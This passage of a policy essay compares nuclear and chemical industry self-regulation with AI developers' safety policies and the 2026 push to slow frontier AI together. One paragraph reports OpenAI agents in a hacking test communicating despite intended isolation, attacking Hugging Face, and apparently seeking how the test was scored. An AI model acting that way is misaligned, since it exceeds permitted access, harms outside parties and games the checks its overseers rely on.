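David and his co-authors measured safety by how often reactors shut down unexpectedly. Most of these shutdowns begin with a scram, in which control rods quickly enter the core to stop the nuclear reaction. A scram at high power strains the equipment and can turn one fault into several. The researchers followed 47 plants from 1976 to 1991, allowing for differences such as how recently each had refuelled.

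Compared with 1976–79, the average risk of an unplanned shutdown was 20 percent lower in 1980–85 and 49 percent lower in 1986–91. The risk fell significantly at 27 plants and rose significantly at none. Most of the improvement came at plants that started with a high risk. We would expect this if inspectors and other operators put pressure on the worst performers, but plants with an unusually bad few years also tend to improve without pressure.

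The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports that unplanned shutdowns fell nearly tenfold between 1985 and 2007, and that workers' radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of its earlier level.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because the NRC became much stricter at the same time. It required better control rooms and more training, inspected plants more often and, in the late 1980s, kept several closed for years. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as causing a sudden and permanent increase in regulation, and David and colleagues describe the NRC as leading the safety drive. Every operator joined INPO within two years, so there were no American plants outside it for comparison.

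Some evidence suggests that a regulator's scrutiny itself improves safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors later had fewer reportable safety events if their operating licences had taken longer to review. Review length was not random, so other differences between the reactors may explain part of this result.

 The length of a review was not random, so other differences between the reactors may explain part of this.

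### Nuclear plants in a competitive market

For INPO's first two decades, American nuclear operators mostly did not compete for the same customers. Each utility served its own area at prices that regulators set to cover its costs. An operator that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a more reckless one, so operators gained little by not cooperating on safety.

That changed from the late 1990s, when utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to sell their electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't, and found that the sold reactors had fewer emergency shutdowns and fires after the sales and exposed their workers to less radiation. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and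 Tsai, 2019) corrected problems in the data and methods of this kind of research. It found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, and the effect disappeared when 2008 and 2009 were left out. Selling the reactors may not have made them safer, but neither study found that it made them more dangerous.

Hausman suggests that safety and profit went together because a nuclear plant is cheap to run once built, so every day offline is costly. This link depends on a regulator that can shut unsafe plants, and it may fail when a plant is about to close anyway, because its owner has few future profits to protect. Even in a competitive market, a nuclear plant competes largely with fossil fuel plants and can usually sell all the power it makes, so it gains much less from beating another nuclear plant than an AI company gains from beating another AI company.

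### The chemical industry's codes

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. A vice president of Dow Chemical later said that a company could have the best record in the world and still suffer from another company's accident.

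The chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contain more than 100 practices, covering pollution, accidents, transport and dealings with neighbours. The codes require companies to take certain actions but set no targets for the results. One code requires "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, without specifying how large the reduction should be.

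Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody from outside had to check it. The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but when King and Lenox published their study in 2000, it had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the weak enforcement, because it often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

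### What members did about pollution

King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They compared the toxic emissions each plant had to report to the government, weighted by toxicity, with those of plants of similar size and type. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members in any year.

Large firms and firms with well-known names were more likely to join Responsible Care, as expected if they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But firms that polluted more than similar firms were also more likely to join. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1989, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 points among members. When the researchers compared each firm's progress with its own average, membership had no significant effect on its emissions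 relative to similar firms. The study is therefore better evidence that the program failed to reduce pollution than that it made pollution worse. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them appear to pollute more.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of joining the self-regulation program from differences between firms that join and firms that don't. For example, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might make the company more likely to join, but it has no direct effect on the company's plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's pollution then changes, membership is a more plausible cause. Using this approach on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and in some analyses a rise of 7 to 9 percent in toxic air pollution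 per employee. In 2013, with a larger sample of 3,278 plants, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution was falling by about 4 percent a year across the sample, so this increase would offset nearly four years of that decline.

### Why members could free-ride

Suppose membership brings a company goodwill worth 2, and following the codes costs 1. A member that follows them gains 1, while one that ignores them gains 2. If the association expelled a proportion q of the companies that ignored the codes before they got any goodwill, ignoring them would be worth 2(1 − q) on average. A company would then gain more by following the codes only if q were above 1/2, but the association expelled no one, so q was zero.

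King and Lenox describe two problems that damage a scheme. Companies with poor records join to hide among better ones, and existing members stop making an effort. After an accident, a member could even point to its membership as evidence that it had not been negligent. Companies that cooperate only when others do may then give up too. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care, suggests that most companies may comply voluntarily only if somebody compels the minority who would otherwise free-ride.

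Outside checks may not be enough, because a company has little reason to fear an inspection if failing it has no consequences. Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

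### Fewer accidents, but not less pollution

The two researchers who found that members polluted more also found that members had fewer accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years, counting accidents that killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital. By their main method, membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 percent. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the scheme, the reduction was only 0.66 per 100. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, but both methods found that membership reduced accidents.

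One possible explanation is that companies have their own reasons to prevent accidents. Barnett and King found that an accident with an average number of injuries reduced the responsible company's share price by about 1.4 percent within five days, and that a death reduced it by another 2.6 percent. A company that wants to avoid such losses can use other members' advice even if nobody forces it to. Routine pollution attracts less attention, so advice on reducing it may be less welcome.

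### How one company's accident hurts the others

Barnett and King also measured what happened to the share prices of companies that had not had the accident. They studied 735 firms with chemical operations and 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, leaving out Bhopal itself because it was so extreme. After an average accident, other firms in the same line of business lost:

| Period | Fall in other firms' share prices |
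|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

These are net losses, since a rival may also win customers from the company that had the accident. Barnett and King cite a study that found the same pattern in the car industry, where General Motors lost more when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars than the recalling company did.

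After 1989, the harm to other firms fell mainly when the accident happened at a member of Responsible Care. Members and non-members benefited equally, so firms were protected without having to join. Barnett and King think the scheme worked by improving communication. Members opened their plants to visitors, explained the risks to local officials and coordinated their response to emergencies. They did not measure this communication directly, but it would explain how the scheme could calm investors without reducing pollution.

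Whether calming the public encourages safety depends on which companies benefit. In the earlier Stag Hunt, a scandal costs every company 2, careful or not, and the trust threshold is 2/5. If better communication protects only the careful companies, b rises from −2 to 0 and a company needs no trust to cooperate. If it protects the careless ones too, c and d also rise, and the threshold goes back up to 2/3. An industry body that is good at public relations can therefore reduce the shared losses that led companies to create it.

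### Comparing the two schemes

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | INPO inspected every operator and told the others how it compared | Members assessed themselves |
| Shared upside | Warnings about faults, better training and public acceptance | Advice and goodwill, which careless members also received |
| Shared downside | One accident could threaten the whole industry | One accident lowered other firms' share prices |
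| Outside sanctions | The NRC could close a plant | No outside body enforced the codes |
| Advantage from defecting | Small, because operators had few customers in common | Larger, because many firms sold competing products |
| Membership | Every operator | About a tenth of firms, with a third of the plants |

Companies in both industries stood to lose from a common disaster, so fear of one can't explain why one scheme was stricter than the other. Inspection and sanctions are the most obvious explanations. King and Lenox proposed that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result. King later added, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that successful schemes also give members a forum for revising the rules.

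But the industries differed in every other row of the table except shared downside, and we can't tell from two cases which difference mattered. Nuclear operators might have cooperated even without the NRC, because they were few and hardly competed. The NRC might also have achieved most of the improvement without INPO. The contrast in results is also less clear than it looks, because the nuclear studies measured shutdowns, while the least favorable chemical studies measured pollution. Responsible Care may have done rather well on serious accidents.

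### What would be different for AI

Because there are only about eight frontier AI developers, an industry safety body such as the one proposed in 2026 could inspect all of them, and each would notice if another refused to join. But these companies are close rivals, so one that delays a model to satisfy the inspectors may lose customers to the others.

AI products also change much faster. David and colleagues could follow the same 47 plants for 16 years, but an AI model usually stays among the best for only a few months. A year-long inspection would describe a model that customers had already stopped using. Inspectors would do better to examine how a company tests and releases its models. They would also need to check the results, since Responsible Care shows how easily a company can adopt a procedure without achieving much.

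Those results would be difficult to measure because AI companies have no agreed way to measure safety, whereas nuclear inspectors can count emergency reactor shutdowns and chemical regulators can measure emissions. Counting incidents would penalise the companies that look hardest for them, much as honest reporting may have made Responsible Care's members look dirtier. A body that rated companies this way could discourage the monitoring it needs.

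Finally, American AI companies have foreign competitors. The NRC can close any nuclear plant in the United States, and a foreign plant can't easily take over its customers. If an American regulator stopped a company from releasing an AI model, customers in many countries could switch to a Chinese one the same day. After the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators extended peer inspection across borders by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, but no international regulator can close a plant that ignores the association's advice.

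## What AI companies' safety policies say about rivals

AI developers, like the chemical companies, have written their own safety codes. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve companies that have published one. Each company describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions it will take before building or releasing such a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also written that their precautions may depend on what their rivals do, in effect describing themselves as conditional cooperators. How much trust these commitments deserve depends on what would make a company change its conduct, who decides that this has happened, and whether a rival could check.

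### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project with good values if that project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI later cited this clause and a cap on its shareholders' returns as part of a structure meant to give it the right incentives.

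A rival that believed OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help would have less reason to rush its tests for fear of being overtaken by OpenAI. But it would also have to believe that OpenAI would judge its values and safety work good enough, and a company that considers itself the most careful developer may never find a rival that qualifies. The promise also works best when one project is clearly ahead. If OpenAI and two rivals each had a 60 percent chance of success within two years, it would be unclear who should stop and help whom.

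OpenAI has since weakened both assurances. It removed the cap on returns in its 2025 restructuring, and in April 2026 it published new principles that omit the promise to step aside, as Euronews (2026) reported. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that month that the answer to the dangerous allure of AGI was to share the technology broadly so that nobody had sole control. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the promise's status is unclear and a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

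### Permission to relax when a rival is careless

OpenAI's main policy on severe risks is its Preparedness Framework. When it updated the framework in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

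The Decoder reported that an internal safety group makes recommendations under the framework, but OpenAI's management makes the final decisions. A rival could see a public announcement and dispute the reasons for it, but could not easily tell whether OpenAI had relaxed a safeguard without announcing it. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time, but OpenAI has since described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

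The condition about overall risk follows the same logic as the common-disaster model, in which a company has no reason to hold back if its own carelessness adds no danger. That may be true of a single release by one company, but if five companies each relax their safeguards because the previous one did, the risk each adds can look negligible while the total is large.

A company that stays more protective than its rival limits this problem, because it never becomes the least careful developer. One reckless company could still lead the others to lower their safeguards almost to its own level. Misjudging a rival's safeguards could also lead companies to lower their own. Suppose two companies score safeguards out of 10, and both start at 10. Each underestimates the other by 2 points, then settles 1 point above its estimate. The first company estimates 8 and drops to 9, so the second estimates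 7 and drops to 8. After six adjustments they are at 5 and 4, and each has believed all along that it was the more careful one. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts first is therefore at least as important as its promise to stay more protective than its rival.

Google DeepMind's condition is looser. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but did not specify how many organisations or how similar the protocols had to be. In version 3.1, published in April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added a new set of capability levels to track. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers that version an improvement overall but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability. Because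 the condition is so vague and there is so little outside scrutiny, a rival could hardly tell whether Google DeepMind had relaxed a protocol in response to competitors or for reasons of its own.

### Why Anthropic changed its starting point

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary.

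Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always had a footnote making an exception for rivals, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026). In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. From the second version on, it covered any developer that was about to reach one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards, though it said it would also press the US government to act.

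In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so Anthropic had only weak evidence with which to persuade other companies and governments to act.
- Governments were giving priority to competitiveness and economic growth over safety.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND, a research institute, had described its highest standard for preventing the theft of models as "currently not possible".

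Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic listed as current on 2 December 2026, describes a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. An Anthropic executive told TIME, in remarks that Semafor repeated, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

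Anthropic's old and new safety policies both depend on what rivals do. As Williams and Freund explain, the old policy started with strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could weaken if competitors did not match them. The new policy starts with weaker future safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic has kept the protections it already had, so the change affects what it will do about more capable models.

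When companies copy each other's safeguards, the level they start at matters a great deal. Two companies that begin with strong safeguards, and relax them only if the other does, can keep them indefinitely. But if both begin with weak safeguards and wait for the other to improve, their safeguards can stay weak just as long, even if each would gladly match an improvement. For that to change, one of them has to improve without waiting, or somebody else has to get them started.

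The old policy also had a serious flaw. It gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the company would then have to introduce very expensive safeguards or stop. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, think that being honest about such constraints is better than keeping a promise the company would not follow in practice.

### When Anthropic promises to wait

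Anthropic's current commitments about competitors are in an appendix to the policy. Most concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress by automating research.

| What Anthropic has to conclude | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
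| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promise in the first row depends on low exposure rather than trust, because a company that is far ahead can stop for a while without being overtaken. The second row is conditional cooperation in the strict sense. Neither row covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, the situation that worries Anthropic most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and it is free to do more than the appendix requires. In November 2026, for example, it paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco,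 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

Anthropic judges for itself whether the conditions hold, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. Yet it needs "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors before either promise to delay applies. Suppose four competitors are about to build highly capable models and all of them are careful. If Anthropic has an independent 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each, it has only a 41 percent chance of getting it about all four. Otherwise, neither promise would require it to delay, even though all four competitors are careful. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, requires OpenAI to confirm that a rival is careless before it relaxes anything, so a lack of information favours caution.

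These conditions may soon matter in practice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. The disclosure fits the argument that a company will admit more when doing so harms it less, though a company selling shares also has legal reasons to be frank.

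### What outsiders could check

Anthropic shows more of its evidence to outside reviewers than to rivals. Under version 3.4 of its safety policy, at least one external reviewer must see each part of its regular risk reports, with nothing removed except for legal reasons. The reviewers can publish their disagreements and comment on what Anthropic has left out of the public version. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good. Responsible Care's certification of chemical companies gives reason not to expect too much from checking procedures alone.

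METR's work with Anthropic shows why an outside review may only partly reassure a competitor. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR reports that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". A rival therefore has to trust METR's judgement, because the evidence needed to check it would also help the rival compete.

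Even people who have seen the data can disagree about whether a company has reached a threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July 2026 models were low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Zinner notes that, by METR's calculation, the figures in Anthropic's private report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. It would be hard for a rival to accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise when the evidence is this close to the threshold.

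### How an exit clause changes trust

A clause that lets a company stop cooperating with a careless rival limits the company's losses if the rival defects. It also gives the rival a reason to cooperate, as the threat of retaliation does in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

If a safety policy has a clause that lets a company relax its safeguards when a rival is careless, a third company's carelessness can stop two others from cooperating. Suppose two companies are in a Stag Hunt with a trust threshold of 2/3, meaning that each should cooperate only if it is at least 2/3 sure that the other will. The first is 90 percent sure that the second would normally cooperate, so it should cooperate too. Now suppose that the second company will relax its safeguards if any developer anywhere is careless, and that there is a 30 percent chance of this. The first company's trust falls to 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 percent,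 so it should defect, although neither company has become less willing to cooperate with the other. If only a serious lapse by a leading developer could trigger the clause, and the chance of that were 10 percent, trust would be 81 percent and both could still cooperate.

A good exit clause is therefore narrow, and other companies can see when it applies. Anthropic's original "extreme emergency" clause was narrow, but its later versions and OpenAI's clause cover more common kinds of carelessness. OpenAI partly makes up for this by promising to announce any adjustment, which would be awkward to do without a good reason.

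Changing a policy can also reduce trust, whatever the new wording. Williams and Freund report that some people lost confidence in Anthropic's commitments after the 2026 rewrite, because the company had let them believe that its promise to pause was binding. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. A rival might reasonably conclude that any company will rewrite a commitment when it becomes too burdensome. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies but, unlike Anthropic, won't become more transparent.

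Anthropic hopes for the opposite effect, which it calls a "race to the top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes one way this can work. When somebody joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few such messages, Amodei writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If so, careful companies recruit better staff, which raises a and b, and rivals don't need to trust anybody to want the same advantage. Amodei has an interest in believing this, and concedes that the effect is strongest for a leading company, which also speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

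### Whether companies kept earlier promises

A company's record on past promises is some of the best evidence its rivals have of whether it will keep new ones. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and sharing information about risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about its conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over 50 percent. The average for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model, was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

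These scores probably understate what the companies did. A company that guards its models well but says nothing about it publicly scores zero, which is unfair because there are good reasons not to publish the details of a security system. But a rival without inside information sees only what the researchers saw, so the score is still a fair measure of how much trust the company's security can create.

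At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. The twelve companies on METR's list are all among those twenty, so 60 percent had kept the simplest part of the promise, which was to publish a policy. The policies are often vague. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria from risk management in other hazardous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that combined the best parts of all twelve would have scored 52 percent. One of the most common gaps was not specifying when the company would pause development, which is what a rival would most want to know.

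Neither study measured how companies behave when keeping a promise would hurt their business. Publishing a policy takes little effort, and a company can test its models before release without ever delaying one. High scores would therefore be only modest evidence that a company would hold back in a close race.

### What companies have already done together

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, publishes technical reports on topics such as how to test a model's safeguards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their systems, threats from attackers and worrying new capabilities.

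Sharing the first two kinds of information is useful, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. A company also loses few customers by warning its rivals. Even a self-interested company would share such warnings, if only to receive them in return. A company reveals more when it tells rivals about a dangerous new capability, because they may learn what it is about to release. But members share this information in confidence, so outsiders can't tell how much they share or which kinds.

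OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Each relaxed some of its safeguards so the other could test the underlying models. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models made fewer false statements in some tests but refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. At about the same time, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to its models in a dispute over commercial use, but said access for safety testing would continue.

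The exercise took some staff time and caused both companies a little embarrassment. All the models were already on sale, so neither company delayed a launch or revealed an unreleased system. Suppose that 60 percent of safety-minded companies would take part in such an exercise and 40 percent of opportunistic ones would. A company that was 50 percent sure its rival was safety-minded should be 60 percent sure after the rival takes part. The companies would learn more about each other by testing models before release, particularly if each agreed in advance to postpone a launch when the other found a serious fault. Few opportunistic companies would accept that agreement, because they would risk losing sales if a competitor reported a fault.

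## The attempt to slow frontier AI development together in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic gave up very little by testing each other's models in 2025. In the second half of 2026, the leading American AI companies began to discuss developing their models more slowly, which would require them to give up much more.

### From a staff statement to a delayed training run

By late June, Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had warned that antitrust law might prevent one. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow too fast for people to understand or control the systems. Because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government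 to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

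In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) traces the day's reactions. Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m., and an hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction but its details needed work.

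Amodei's plan had three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, whatever its rivals did.

Nine days later, the Associated Press reported that a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the alleged coordination could harm paying subscribers.

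On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI. The signatories were the four companies in the lawsuit, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord calls for four layers of control:

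- internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. None of the four layers requires a company to slow down. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

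On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to protect its models better against theft and to improve their alignment (how reliably they behave as intended). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI also wants to pace development, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On 4 December, Anthropic published a paper by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, on how to measure capabilities for pacing development.

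### Words, promises and costly acts

These events differ greatly in what they cost the companies:

| Event | Kind | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Staff sign the July statement | Words | None, because the companies did not sign |
| Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse Amodei's essay | Words | Possible embarrassment later |
| OpenAI says it will admit embedded evaluators | Promise | Some loss of secrecy, if it keeps the promise |
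| Six companies sign the White House accord | Promise | The price of audits, with no legal penalty for skipping them |
| Anthropic starts work with embedded evaluators | Act | Some loss of secrecy |
| OpenAI decides not to sell shares to the public in 2026 | Act | Slower access to investors' money |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Act | At least six weeks in a close race |

OpenAI's decision to postpone its share sale is hard to interpret. Altman said that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. But a company can postpone a share sale for many reasons, and doing so need not slow any research.

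The training delay is the clearest sacrifice. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. Another rough estimate uses sales on OpenRouter. If twelve weeks of rivals' progress halves an unchanged model's share of revenue, a model launched six weeks late should lose about 29 percent of the share it could have had. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic made up some of the time later.

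The delay looks much less impressive when judged by how much safer it makes the world. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled its effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In their model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 percent of six weeks. Both figures can be right, because a company can fall well behind its rivals while the field as a whole barely slows. Anthropic also continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, so it stopped only part of its own progress.

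Most of the delay's value therefore depends on whether rivals respond to it. Suppose OpenAI concludes that Anthropic is serious and postpones a training run of its own. The two delays could then persuade Google to do the same, and other companies might follow. If no rival responds, Anthropic will have given up a lot to gain a few days.

The delay is good but imperfect evidence of Anthropic's intentions, because a company that cared only about profit would also want to stop thieves from copying its models, and might accept a short delay to prevent it. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. This is harder to explain by fear of theft. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

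### Whether the companies had reason to trust each other

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. Like the Asilomar principles, the statement let people who had worried privately see how many others shared their concern, including senior staff at rival companies. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

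The signatories revealed only that they wanted the option of slowing down. A chief scientist can't commit a company by signing a statement, and the comments published with this one were personal. In one, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." That is consistent with both a Prisoner's Dilemma and a Stag Hunt, so we can't infer from it whether reassurance would be enough.

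The endorsements in September carried more weight because Amodei, Musk and Altman run their companies. Musk's was probably the most informative to rivals, who had less reason to expect it because he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. The four men agreed that development should slow, but Berkowitz pointed out that they still had to settle what "slow" meant. A company that slowed by 5 percent and one that slowed by 50 percent could both claim to be pacing, and each could accuse the other of breaking an understanding that they had never spelled out.

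That same night, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that serve the companies.

Asking for evidence that requires a sacrifice is reasonable, but a sincere company that doubted its rivals would fail this test just as an opportunist would. The companies most likely to pass are those that already trust their rivals or can absorb the losses from going first. Anthropic partly passed eleven weeks later, though six weeks is much less than Sacks seemed to have in mind, and Gao's remark about stopping still applies.

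### Evaluators inside the companies

To slow down together, companies need a way to see one another's unreleased work. Amodei proposes *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, explains that evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei reported that Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators by November.

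As Fudenberg and Koh suggested, placing evaluators on site at AI companies could help rivals detect a breach sooner. An evaluator there could notice a large training run long before a rival saw its results.

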